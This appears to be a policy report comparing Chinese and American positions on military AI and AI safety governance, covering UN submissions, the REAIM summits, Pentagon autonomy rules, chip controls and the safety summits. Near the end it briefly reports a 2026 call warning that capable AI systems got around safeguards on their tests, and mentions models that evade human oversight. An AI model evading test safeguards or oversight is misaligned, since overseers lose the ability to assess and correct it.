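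The phrase could still constrain China one day. China addresses it to "major countries", including itself, so if China overtook the United States in military AI, Washington could cite the rule against Beijing. China's forces are already much stronger than those of neighbours such as Vietnam and the Philippines, but its papers on military AI do not apply the rule to that imbalance.

### The submission of April 2025

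In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which the Netherlands and South Korea had drafted. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI, with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. China answered on 21 April 2025 with *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a paper from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

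The 2025 restatement repeats much of the 2021 paper. China again asks major countries not to seek absolute military advantage, and wants weapons kept under human control with people ultimately responsible for them. It also calls for tiered management and steps against proliferation, and still says that AI must not become a tool of invasion or hegemony.

The main new slogan in the 2025 restatement is a "people-centered approach in military applications of AI". China explains it by repeating the 2021 paper's points about human responsibility and human control and adding respect for human dignity and human rights. It also offers to discuss the concept further with other governments. The approach changes little about what a commander may do, but it gives Chinese diplomats a principle of their own to put into UN texts.

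The proposal for a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" has more substance. Testing by level of risk is a central idea of safety-centred governance, and China applies it to military AI, which the European Union's AI Act excludes. But China does not say who would run the tests, what result would keep a system out of service, or whether other countries would see the results. It wants each country to build its own legal system according to "national conditions".

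Several of the firmer requests from 2021 are missing:

- suspension of weapons "at any time"
- limits on the military use of AI data
- self-restraint in research and development
- human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life
- a warning against using dangerous technologies prematurely
- the prevention of misuse and malicious use of weapons

The 2025 restatement replaces the universal international regime proposed in 2021 with "governance frameworks based on broad participation", and reduces the 2021 paper's long complaint about technology barriers to a clause about not hindering peaceful uses.

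The resolution's focus may explain why the restatement omits the line on suspension, since that line was about weapons and the Secretary-General had asked mainly about other uses. It does not explain why China left out the points on data and on restraint in research, which apply to all military AI. China had not withdrawn any of the 2021 paper, which it summarised with approval in the same document. The restatement gives more detail than the 2021 paper on how governments should manage military AI and less on what they should give up.

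Neither document mentions terrorists, though the warnings about proliferation could cover them. A government that wanted to present terrorism as the central danger of AI would probably have named it in a paper on AI and international security.

### The white paper and the remarks of March 2026

*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, published by China's State Council Information Office in November 2025, covers military AI in the same chapter as outer space and cyberspace. According to *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, this chapter is a marked change from China's 2005 white paper, which concentrated on older subjects such as missiles, landmines and small arms. The foundation sees the chapter as a sign that China wants to shape the rules in new fields.

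The State Council Information Office repeats the people-centered approach to AI and adds that human beings, not weapons, should decide the outcome of a war. It wants all relevant weapons under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". Human control seems to mean obedience to the chain of command, which allows weapons considerable autonomy as long as they do what their commanders intended. The line on suspension is missing again, and since this text does discuss weapons, the focus of the UN resolution cannot fully explain the omission.

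China also says in the white paper that it will not take part in an AI arms race and that it "advances its military intelligence" according to its own needs and global trends. "Military intelligence" here almost certainly translates the Chinese term for bringing AI into the armed forces, not spying. Together, the two statements leave China free to match whatever others build. In the opening chapter, China accuses "a certain country", plainly the United States, of seeking "absolute strategic superiority".

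Defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin made the charge more directly in his March 2026 remarks on the Pentagon's demands to AI companies. According to The Truth International's *Beijing raises ethical concerns over battlefield algorithms*, he opposed using AI for absolute military dominance and warned that letting algorithms "determine life and death" could erode accountability in war. He also raised the possibility of a future like that in *The Terminator*.

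Jiang was commenting on a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an American frontier AI developer. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon then took what Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. In this case Jiang, a Chinese military spokesman, was defending limits close to those Anthropic had set for its own model. His reported remarks did not cover the terms on which Chinese companies supply the Chinese armed forces.

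His warning about algorithms also goes further than China's written texts, which apply human control to "relevant weapon systems". Software that analyses intelligence and proposes targets may not count as a weapon system. According to Wang (2026), in *Could military AI use be on the agenda*, the United States used such software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, in its war with Iran, and relied on AI more heavily there than in any earlier war. The American rules have the same gap. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that people still read the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon as covering drones and munitions, and that it should expressly cover the software that directs them.

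### The Pentagon's rules in 2026

The closest American counterpart to China's papers is an internal order that binds American forces and contains no proposals for other countries. The Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* took effect in January 2023 and replaced a version from 2012. Anyone in the department who wants to develop an autonomous weapon must take it through a review by senior officials, unless an exemption applies. The directive does not ban such weapons or require a human "in the loop", a person who approves each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made both points about the 2012 version, and both still hold for the 2023 version.

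The directive also requires clear procedures for operators to switch the system on and off. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or prompt the operator for further instructions. The jammed loitering munition could therefore keep searching only inside its assigned area and only until its thirty minutes were up. China's 2021 wording is stricter because it calls for people to be able to suspend the weapon at any time. The American wording is more useful to an engineer, who can build in time and area limits that still work when the machine loses contact with its operator.

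It is hard to tell how much the review has restrained the Pentagon. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that no weapon had yet needed the review. The deputy defense secretary can also waive most of it in cases of "urgent military need". After the 2023 revision, the department would not say which weapons were under review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

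In the June 2026 memorandum, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to have been published by early December. The White House wants faster adoption of AI with fewer barriers, but it also wants military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Xi Jinping's 2018 formula, that AI must be *anquan*, reliable and controllable, is very similar. Governments with very different armies can agree on these adjectives because none of them specifies how quickly a person must be able to intervene.

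Some members of Congress want firmer rules. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would manage the risks of a quick rewrite, particularly shorter testing and less room for commanders to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee had already approved a draft law on 10 June. Liang says it would require a way to intervene in or terminate the operation of every covered system, records of how the system chose its targets, and a register of failures and near misses. It would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House version was much less specific, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

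The Senate draft would enact a rule similar to the suspension rule that China proposed in 2021 and left out of its 2025 texts. The draft's register of failures would also extend incident reporting, one of the main tools of safety-centred governance, to weapons.

### What the two militaries are building

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) expects the next kind of war to be "intelligentized", with AI used in command, reconnaissance, weapons and supply. Chinese strategists place it after mechanised warfare, which depended on tanks and aircraft, and "informatized" warfare, which depends on networks and precision weapons. The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. In 2022 Xi told the Communist Party's congress that the armed forces should develop unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities faster.

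Part of the attraction is speed, since a force that finds and attacks targets faster than its enemy can decide how to respond has a large advantage. Speed conflicts with human control, because a person who has to understand and approve each step slows the process down. American planners face the same conflict. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS argues that human operators will not be able to keep up with the volume of data or the pace of decisions in a war between unmanned systems.

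Public purchasing records show that the PLA is buying AI-related equipment as well as developing doctrine. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University, examined 343 equipment contracts from 2020 related to AI, including purchases of autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis tools and target recognition software. The researchers could see only what Chinese military units and defence companies had published, so secret programmes were probably missing. Also in 2020, a Chinese state-owned research institute tested a truck that launched a swarm of loitering munitions from 48 tubes. At the Beijing parade of September 2025, the PLA displayed unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines.

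The contracts and parades show that "self-restraint" has not meant staying out of military AI. They do not violate the 2021 paper, which accepts the development of advanced weapons. They cannot show whether an operator could halt the swarm after launch, or whether the PLA has held back from anything it could have built.

American practice is at least as ambitious as China's and much easier to follow. CSIS reports that the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million and that its budget request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the new command is due to reach its first working stage by October 2027. CSIS thinks Russia has come closest to fielding a drone that can carry out a whole mission alone.

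### Whether the papers bind China

Critics object that China's papers restrict other countries but not China. The texts partly support this. The rules against absolute advantage, exclusive groups of allies and technology barriers would mainly constrain the United States. The rules that would constrain China equally are either vague, like self-restraint, or absent from the 2025 texts, like suspension at any time. The White House makes the harsher charge that unnamed competitors use autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It gives no examples, and there is too little public evidence on Chinese weapons to confirm or refute the charge.

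China's defenders can reply that no major military lets foreigners verify its AI. The Pentagon will not list the weapons it has reviewed, so it has little standing to demand inspections of the PLA. Araya and He (2024), in *US-China Multilateralism in the Age of Military AI*, also found that no country had yet produced a coherent policy for governing AI on the battlefield.

There are also technical reasons for this. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may run different software, and a military that let inspectors read the software would also show them how to defeat it.

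China accepts intrusive inspection in other fields. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than any other member, according to a State Council Information Office white paper. That treaty has defined substances, declared sites and a permanent inspectorate, none of which exists for military AI. On nuclear weapons, China argues in the same white paper that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most at present and that each country should decide what to disclose. Its papers on military AI similarly state China's intentions but do not offer access.

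The reply is weaker on domestic checks. The Pentagon has published its directive on autonomy in weapons, so senators can quote it in letters and journalists can ask whether a weapon complies. In October 2026 Congress's watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects do not always follow the department's guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). These checks are incomplete and have not stopped the Pentagon from expanding its use of AI, but they have exposed failures that a foreign government can cite. The PLA appears to have published no comparable rule, so even a well-informed Chinese citizen could not say which order an officer would break by launching a weapon that nobody can call back.

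## The summits on responsible military AI

China wrote its 2021 paper and its later restatements alone. At the three REAIM summits, other governments drafted the principles and invited China to endorse them. China endorsed them in The Hague in 2023, but not in Seoul in 2024 or A Coruña in 2026. None of the summit texts is legally binding, so they should have been easy for China to support if, as its critics say, it wants military risk at the centre of AI diplomacy.

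### One endorsement and two refusals

The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first summit, which closed on 16 February 2023 with a Call to Action. The Dutch foreign minister said that day that more than 60 countries had endorsed it (Hoekstra, 2023, *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*). A month later, GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) put the number at 57, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia, which the organisers had not invited. Israel took part but did not sign, according to Sterling's *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023). The text was modest, and Jessica Dorsey, a law professor in Utrecht, told Sterling that under it states could develop whatever they liked as long as they called it responsible.

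At the Seoul summit in September 2024, 61 countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia, supported the Blueprint for Action, according to a South Korean government document cited in The Readable's *Full statement* (2024). China was one of roughly 30 countries that sent a government representative but did not back the text.

Support then fell sharply. In A Coruña on 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the Pathways to Action, but China, the United States and most other governments there did not. By July, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, listed 45 endorsements. A Reuters report, published in Dawn as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), attributed part of the hesitation to tension between the United States and its European allies. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on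 the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. The same report wrongly implies that China had also not endorsed the text in The Hague. Kenya is due to host a fourth summit in April 2027.

### What changed between the texts

| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing states | 57, or "more than 60" | 61 | 35 at the close, 45 by July |
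| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Role of people | "responsible and accountable for decisions"; "human oversight" | "human judgement and control over the use of force" | AI should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement" |
| Nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | "human control and involvement" | Not mentioned |
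| Terrorists | Not mentioned | As possible users of AI to obtain weapons of mass destruction | As a threat to military data |
| Main practical steps | Exchange of good practice, national strategies | Also testing, legal reviews and confidence-building | Also audit trails, incident reporting and possible visits to facilities |

In The Hague, REAIM (2023) did not use the phrase "human control". The Seoul wording is stronger. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024) calls for "appropriate human involvement", including "appropriate measures that relate to" human judgement and control, but a government could meet that standard without guaranteeing that anyone can stop a particular weapon. In A Coruña, REAIM (2026) again left out "human control" and let the degree of human involvement depend on the situation, the function and the technology. China's own formula, that relevant weapons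 must always remain under human control, is stricter than all three, so it is unlikely that China refused because the texts demanded too much control over weapons in general.

Nuclear weapons are a more plausible point of disagreement. The Seoul text calls for "human control and involvement" in every action critical to "informing and executing" a state's decisions on using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the clause well beyond the order to launch, presumably to software that analyses satellite images or alerts a leader to incoming missiles. Two months after Seoul, Xi Jinping agreed with Joe Biden on a narrower commitment, that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China could therefore accept the principle of human control and still object to the Seoul wording.

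China also refused to endorse the 2026 A Coruña text, even though it has no nuclear clause. That does not entirely rule out the Seoul text's nuclear clause as a reason. REAIM described the A Coruña text as a step towards putting the principles of the two earlier texts into practice, and asked governments to promote all three to their industries. A government that endorsed it would also have indirectly backed the Seoul text and its nuclear clause.

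Two other passages in the Seoul text may have bothered China. One calls for "robust control and security measures" to keep "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI. It does not define such actors, and it protects access to AI only in non-military fields. Chinese diplomats who already object to American limits on chip exports could easily read it as support for those limits. The other passage acknowledges a list of related initiatives, including an American declaration that China had not joined and the General Assembly's 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, on which China had abstained. This is a weaker reason to refuse, because the passage acknowledges the initiatives without endorsing them.

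The A Coruña text is the closest of the three to safety-centred governance. It lists loss of control among the risks of military AI and warns that testing methods may not keep up with fast advances, "including Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) or even Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)". It also calls for incident reporting, risk assessments before deployment, and attention to unexpected behaviour. China and the United States both declined the text, which combined military rules with several safeguards Western governments had asked for in civilian AI.

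### What the Chinese delegations said

China's message hardly changed between the summit where it signed and the two where it did not. In The Hague, its ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, opposed the pursuit of "absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI", according to SHINE's *China attaches great importance to AI security governance*. He wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and objected to barriers in science and technology. China endorsed the Call to Action although it contains none of these demands. The document also warns that a state that adopts AI too slowly may end up at a military disadvantage, which is hard to square with China's call for restraint.

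In Seoul, Ma Shengkun of the foreign ministry's arms control department asked all countries, especially major powers, to respect each other's security concerns and to prevent misperception and an arms race. According to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), he also recommended risk assessments, staff training and tiered management. The first two appear in the A Coruña text, which China later declined to endorse. After the Seoul summit, ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China's principles were well recognised by other parties. Global Times complained that foreign media had "hyped" China's decision not to back the Blueprint, but neither official explained the decision in their reported remarks.

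Li Chijiang's speech in A Coruña followed the five principles Mao had listed in Seoul: prudence, a people-centered approach, AI for good, agile governance and multilateralism. In the ministry's readout, translated by Geopolitechs, he asked countries to abandon their "obsession with absolute military advantage". He also said China would bring more AI into its armed forces, stay out of an arms race and keep its policy transparent. According to Li, military AI had already brought good results in peacekeeping and humanitarian aid. Again, the readout does not explain why China stayed out of the declaration.

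Jin Liang, a reporter for the Communist Party newspaper Beijing Daily, did offer reasons. He wrote that China doubted vague principles such as "responsible use", feared that the framework would entrench Western dominance at the expense of developing countries, and needed room to develop its own military AI. This is press commentary, and the reasons are hard to reconcile with his description of the declaration as lacking practical binding force. Ghana, Kenya, Senegal, Pakistan and the Philippines all endorsed the declaration, so they evidently did not share the fear of Western dominance, or did not think it decisive. The need for room to develop military AI is the more believable motive, and Jin attributed much the same one to the United States.

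### The American declaration of 2023

The United States used the summit in The Hague to launch rules of its own. Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, presented them on the closing day and said that Washington was open to any country interested in joining. The final text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, followed in November 2023. It is not binding either, but its ten measures are more practical than the Call to Action. Among other things, states that endorse it agree to:

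- carry out legal reviews or take similar steps to keep military AI within the law
- have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences
- make the methods, data and documentation auditable by their own defence staff
- give each system a well-defined use and test it throughout its life
- train the people who use it or approve its use
- be able to detect unintended behaviour and respond, for example by switching the system off

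Under another American measure, states should monitor systems that keep learning after deployment to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. China's 2018 condition on evolving weapons dealt with the same danger. The American measure is more modest than a ban, but it applies to weapons that armies might actually buy. As in China's papers, outsiders have no right to check compliance. Endorsing states promise only to release "appropriate information" about what they have done.

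The February 2023 version of the US declaration, described in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, had a clause on human control of nuclear weapons that was nearly identical to the one later adopted in Seoul. The final version, from November, does not mention nuclear weapons. So the United States was willing to support the principle in Seoul after removing it from its own declaration.

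Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye and members of the European Union were among the states that joined, according to *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026). CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) reported that Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic also joined. By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed. They met that month in the United States and planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

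China appears to have given no public reason for staying out. It had little to gain by joining. The measures came from the United States, only endorsing states could refine them, and the text does not address absolute advantage or technology barriers. China wanted the UN to lead, and it would have been joining late a group that its main rival had founded.

Under Donald Trump's second presidency the declaration has lost most of its American backing. There is no sign that the United States has formally withdrawn. But in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (February 2026), Horowitz and Kahn described work under the declaration to help other countries as something done "previously" and suggested that REAIM take over some of it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration complained that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation, as Grantland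 and colleagues note. At the UN, the United States voted for the first resolution on military AI in 2024 but against the next in 2025. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, links the change to Trump's aim of global dominance in the technology. The United States told the other delegations that it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI".

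### Why China refused

The easiest explanation to dismiss is that China was copying the United States. The United States endorsed the Seoul text and China did not. In December 2025 the full General Assembly adopted the second military AI resolution by 167 votes to 5, with the United States against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists China neither among the five opponents nor among the five that abstained, so China almost certainly voted in favour. The American refusal in A Coruña may still have made it easier for China to refuse, since nobody could single China out.

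China's preference for the UN is a better explanation, but only a partial one. At the summit where China endorsed the Call to Action, Tan also asked for the UN to take the lead, so China was willing to endorse a text from outside the UN despite that preference. The UN alternative later improved. UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* dates the General Assembly's first consideration of the subject to its 2024 session, and the first resolution passed that December, three months after Seoul. By the time of A Coruña, China could show interest in military AI through a UN process that required less of it. In June 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, spoke at the UN exchanges set up by the second resolution and called for a consensus-based framework with "universal participation", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses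 UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) rejects the idea that the UN track drew governments away from the summits, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored both. This shows that the two sponsors did not intend a rivalry, but not how China saw the choice. China's apparent vote for the UN resolution does not settle the matter either, because China may have preferred the resolution for being milder. It mainly arranged for governments to exchange views, while the A Coruña text called for them to keep audit trails and report incidents.

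Objections to particular clauses seem the most likely reason China did not endorse the Seoul text. The text was only somewhat more demanding than its predecessor, and the UN process had not yet begun, but the passages on nuclear weapons and irresponsible actors were new. A later UN vote fits this reading. In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, and China was not among the nine states that voted against it, so China must have abstained. This suggests discomfort with detailed nuclear commitments but not outright rejection. Britain and the United States, which had both endorsed the Seoul clause, voted against the resolution.

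Reluctance to be bound is a more plausible explanation for China's decision not to endorse the A Coruña text. The text was not legally binding, but endorsing it would have given other governments specific things to ask China about. It invites governments to share their oversight arrangements and methods of legal review, consider visits to facilities, and appoint an official responsible for military AI. Governments could withhold anything they considered sensitive, but China would still have found such questions awkward because its armed forces appear to have published no equivalent of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

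Most likely, China objected to specific clauses in Seoul and to the level of detail in A Coruña, and by 2026 the UN offered a convenient alternative. This is an inference from texts and votes, and a clear statement from a Chinese official could overturn it.

The summits do not fit well with the claim that China steers AI diplomacy towards military risk and terrorism. China endorsed only one of the three summit texts, and it was the only one that mentioned neither nuclear weapons nor terrorists. China did raise military risk at the summits. In The Hague and A Coruña it criticised the pursuit of absolute advantage, a complaint aimed mainly at the United States, and in Seoul it warned of an arms race. But it has been much more willing to say what major powers should renounce than to accept detailed rules for its own forces. Since 2025 the United States has also been unwilling to accept such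 rules from an international body.

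## The AI safety summits and China's 2023 Initiative

The AI safety summits test the critics' claim better than the military summits do, because their subject was AI models rather than weapons. A Chinese delegation that wanted to discuss armies or terrorists would have had to raise those topics itself. China had also set out its own position before the first summit, at Bletchley Park. Xi Jinping had announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a general proposal for international AI rules, two weeks earlier, on 18 October 2023.

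### What the Bletchley signers promised

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They saw particular risks in frontier models. People might misuse the models on purpose, or the models might cause harm through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a model does something its makers did not want. They worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and thought the harm could be catastrophic.

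The signers promised each other fairly little. They agreed to identify shared risks, study them together, and develop domestic policies that might include evaluation metrics and safety-testing tools. They also agreed to support an international research network and meet again in 2024. They said developers of frontier models had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans. Each country could classify risks according to its national circumstances. The signers set no level of danger at which a developer would have to stop and no duty to report incidents, which is why Sheehan could say the text placed no new requirements on them.

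The declaration does not mention military use or terrorism. China signed it, which is some evidence that China does not insist on including those subjects, though signing required almost nothing of it.

Britain, as host, called the declaration a landmark agreement in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the second day, a smaller group of governments reached a more practical agreement with leading AI companies that governments should take part in testing models before and after release. China was not in that group. Most of the later summits followed the same pattern, with China signing a general text but taking no part in the working arrangement.

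### The Initiative, clause by clause

Xi presented the Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The forum is for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme, most of which build no frontier models but want access to them.

China then sent the text to the UN Secretary-General. The United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) lists the agenda items to which the text applied, including arms control, sustainable development, information security, the biological weapons treaty, and cybercrime.

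The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) has three introductory paragraphs and eleven points. The table compares each point with the Bletchley Declaration.

| China's point | What it asks for | Counterpart at Bletchley |
|---|---|---|
| People-centered development | AI that raises human wellbeing and helps with problems such as climate change | Yes, in similar words |
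| Sovereignty | Suppliers obey the laws of the countries they serve; nobody uses AI to manipulate opinion or interfere abroad | Disinformation only |
| AI for good | Action against misuse by terrorists and criminals; prudence in military AI, "especially" from major countries | Misuse in general; nothing on armies |
| Equal rights | Every country may develop and use AI; open-source sharing; no exclusive groups or supply barriers | None, apart from support for developing countries |
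| Testing by risk level | Assessment, tiered management, AI always under human control, systems that people can monitor and trace | Yes, the closest match on safety |
| Privacy | Laws on personal data, no theft or leaks | Yes, in brief |
| Non-discrimination | No bias in data, design or products | Yes, in brief |
| Ethics | Ethical review, accountability, clear responsibilities | Yes, in brief |
| Participation | Gradual, consensus-based decisions that respect national differences | Inclusive dialogue, but no consensus rule |
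| Technology for governance | AI tools that help to prevent AI risks | Partly, as tools for safety testing |
| Developing countries and the UN | More say for poorer countries; talks on a UN institution to govern AI | Help with capacity, but no institution |

The two texts overlap more than their supporters' quarrel suggests. China asked for a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" before any Western government had persuaded it to sign a text about testing. It also made the organisations that research and develop AI responsible for human control. China's military papers use that phrase when discussing weapons and commanders, but here it describes a duty of laboratories, as in safety-centred governance.

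The AI safety summits and China's 2023 Initiative differ on what makes an AI system dangerous. At Bletchley, governments singled out models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day, because nobody fully understands what such models can do. China's Initiative has no separate category for these frontier models. Officials would sort all AI by risk, so a frontier model would go through the same system as a program for screening job applicants. That could work if the top tier were strict enough, but China did not describe any of the tiers.

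The Initiative has one sentence on military AI and another with a clause on terrorism. Both come before the point on testing, which partly supports the critics, but after manipulation of opinion and interference in other countries. Far more of the text is about sovereignty, equal rights, barriers to trade and the voice of developing countries. Read on its own, the document suggests that China's main worry was exclusion from the technology and from the talks where governments write the rules.

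The sovereignty point also has a domestic side. China asks suppliers to "strictly abide" by local law, which in China includes political censorship. An American chatbot sold there would have to avoid the same subjects as a Chinese one. In China's defense, every government expects foreign companies to obey its laws, as does the European Union. But Bletchley's signers listed human rights and transparency among the things AI policy should protect, while the Initiative promises much more loosely to respect "the rights and interests of humanity."

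### The argument over chips

China's objection to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" clearly refers to US export controls, although it does not name the United States. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It tightened the rules on 17 October 2023, one day before Xi announced the Initiative. Chinese officials must have written most of the text before then, so they were responding to the policy as a whole, not just the latest changes.

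The Chinese argument is roughly that governments have long restricted trade in weapons on national security grounds, as China does, but an AI chip is not a weapon. The same chip can train a translation program, a model that looks for new drugs, or software that picks military targets. If a possible military use were enough to justify a ban, a government could ban nearly any advanced technology and cite national security to hold back a competitor. On this view, the countries that would lose most are those that have no part in the rivalry and just want cheaper AI.

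A Fudan University scholar restated the case in September 2026 in *“卡罗来纳原则”藏着美国利己盘算* (roughly, "The Carolina Principles conceal selfish American calculations"), a Global Times commentary. He pointed out that Washington asks other countries to lower their barriers to AI while it withholds advanced chips from China, and argued that the United States spreads technology to partners but restricts competitors' access to it. He also warned developing countries that renting a foreign cloud service would not give them chips, engineers or an industry of their own.

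American officials answer that the chips' many uses are the problem, because nobody can track a chip once it has arrived, and a civilian buyer can pass it to the armed forces or rent them computing time. They can cite China's policy of military-civil fusion and the equipment contracts that the Georgetown researchers studied. Biden administration officials also denied wanting to hold back China's economy. They described a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies and open trade in the rest.

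Both governments have weakened their own case. In December 2025 Donald Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, a powerful model but not its newest, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Taking a share of the revenue does not keep chips out of targeting systems, so the decision made the controls look partly commercial. China restricted exports of rare earths in 2025, and civilian manufacturers ran short of magnets, which is hard to reconcile with the Initiative's opposition to disrupting supply chains.

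In the dispute over chip controls, Washington justifies the controls mainly by the military danger of AI, and Beijing replies that the technology is mostly civilian. This reverses their usual roles. It is important evidence against the claim that China militarises the debate, because chip controls have shaped the AI industry more than any summit declaration has.

### From Bletchley to the Paris Call

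Western governments followed the Bletchley text by setting up AI safety institutes. The United States announced one during the summit, to match Britain's, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023). The institutes' technical staff test models, often before release and with the developer's agreement, for skills such as helping an amateur make a pathogen or breaking into a computer network.

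At the Seoul summit of May 2024, sixteen companies, including the Beijing developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish risk thresholds. A threshold is the level of danger a company decides in advance not to tolerate, for example a model that would substantially help a novice build a biological weapon. A company would not develop or release a model that it could not keep below its threshold. The companies set their own thresholds, so two of them could test the same model and reach different decisions.

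Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a parallel statement in Seoul and agreed to work on thresholds for governments. Their examples included models that help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. China sent a delegation but did not sign. This is the best evidence for the critics from the summits, because the statement turned Bletchley's general worry into something a tester could measure. It is not evidence that China wanted more about terrorism, since the statement already covered terrorists who seek such weapons.

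The table shows how China and the United States responded to the main texts and groups.

| Text or group | Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley agreement on testing | November 2023 | Left out | Joined |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | Attended, did not sign | Signed |
| Network of AI safety institutes | November 2024 | Not a member | Member and host |
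| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Signed | Refused |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| G20 Carolina Principles | September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed, as host |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

China signed the 2025 Paris declaration, which Britain and the United States both refused to sign. The French hosts had moved the subject from frontier risk to "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and the text committed signatories to very little on model safety. Britain complained that it did too little on global governance and national security. The New Delhi declaration was similarly general, so neither text can be used to judge whether China accepts safety-centred rules.

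In September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which warned that capable systems had recently got around the safeguards on their tests. Leaders of more than twenty countries supported it. They asked for safety tests before deployment, independent evaluation and more openness from companies, and they wanted governments to examine an international oversight mechanism that could set common standards and share information on incidents. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that China and the United States had not signed. Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea had not signed either, and the magazine cautioned that a missing signature is not the same as opposition.

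France produced a text of its own seven weeks later. Governments and companies signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) together, and it comes closer than any earlier summit text to a full programme of safety-centred governance. The version in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains these commitments:

- a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering misuse in cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and also loss of control
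- publication of evaluation results that are not sensitive, in a standard format
- mechanisms with which developers can shut a model down, including during training and internal use
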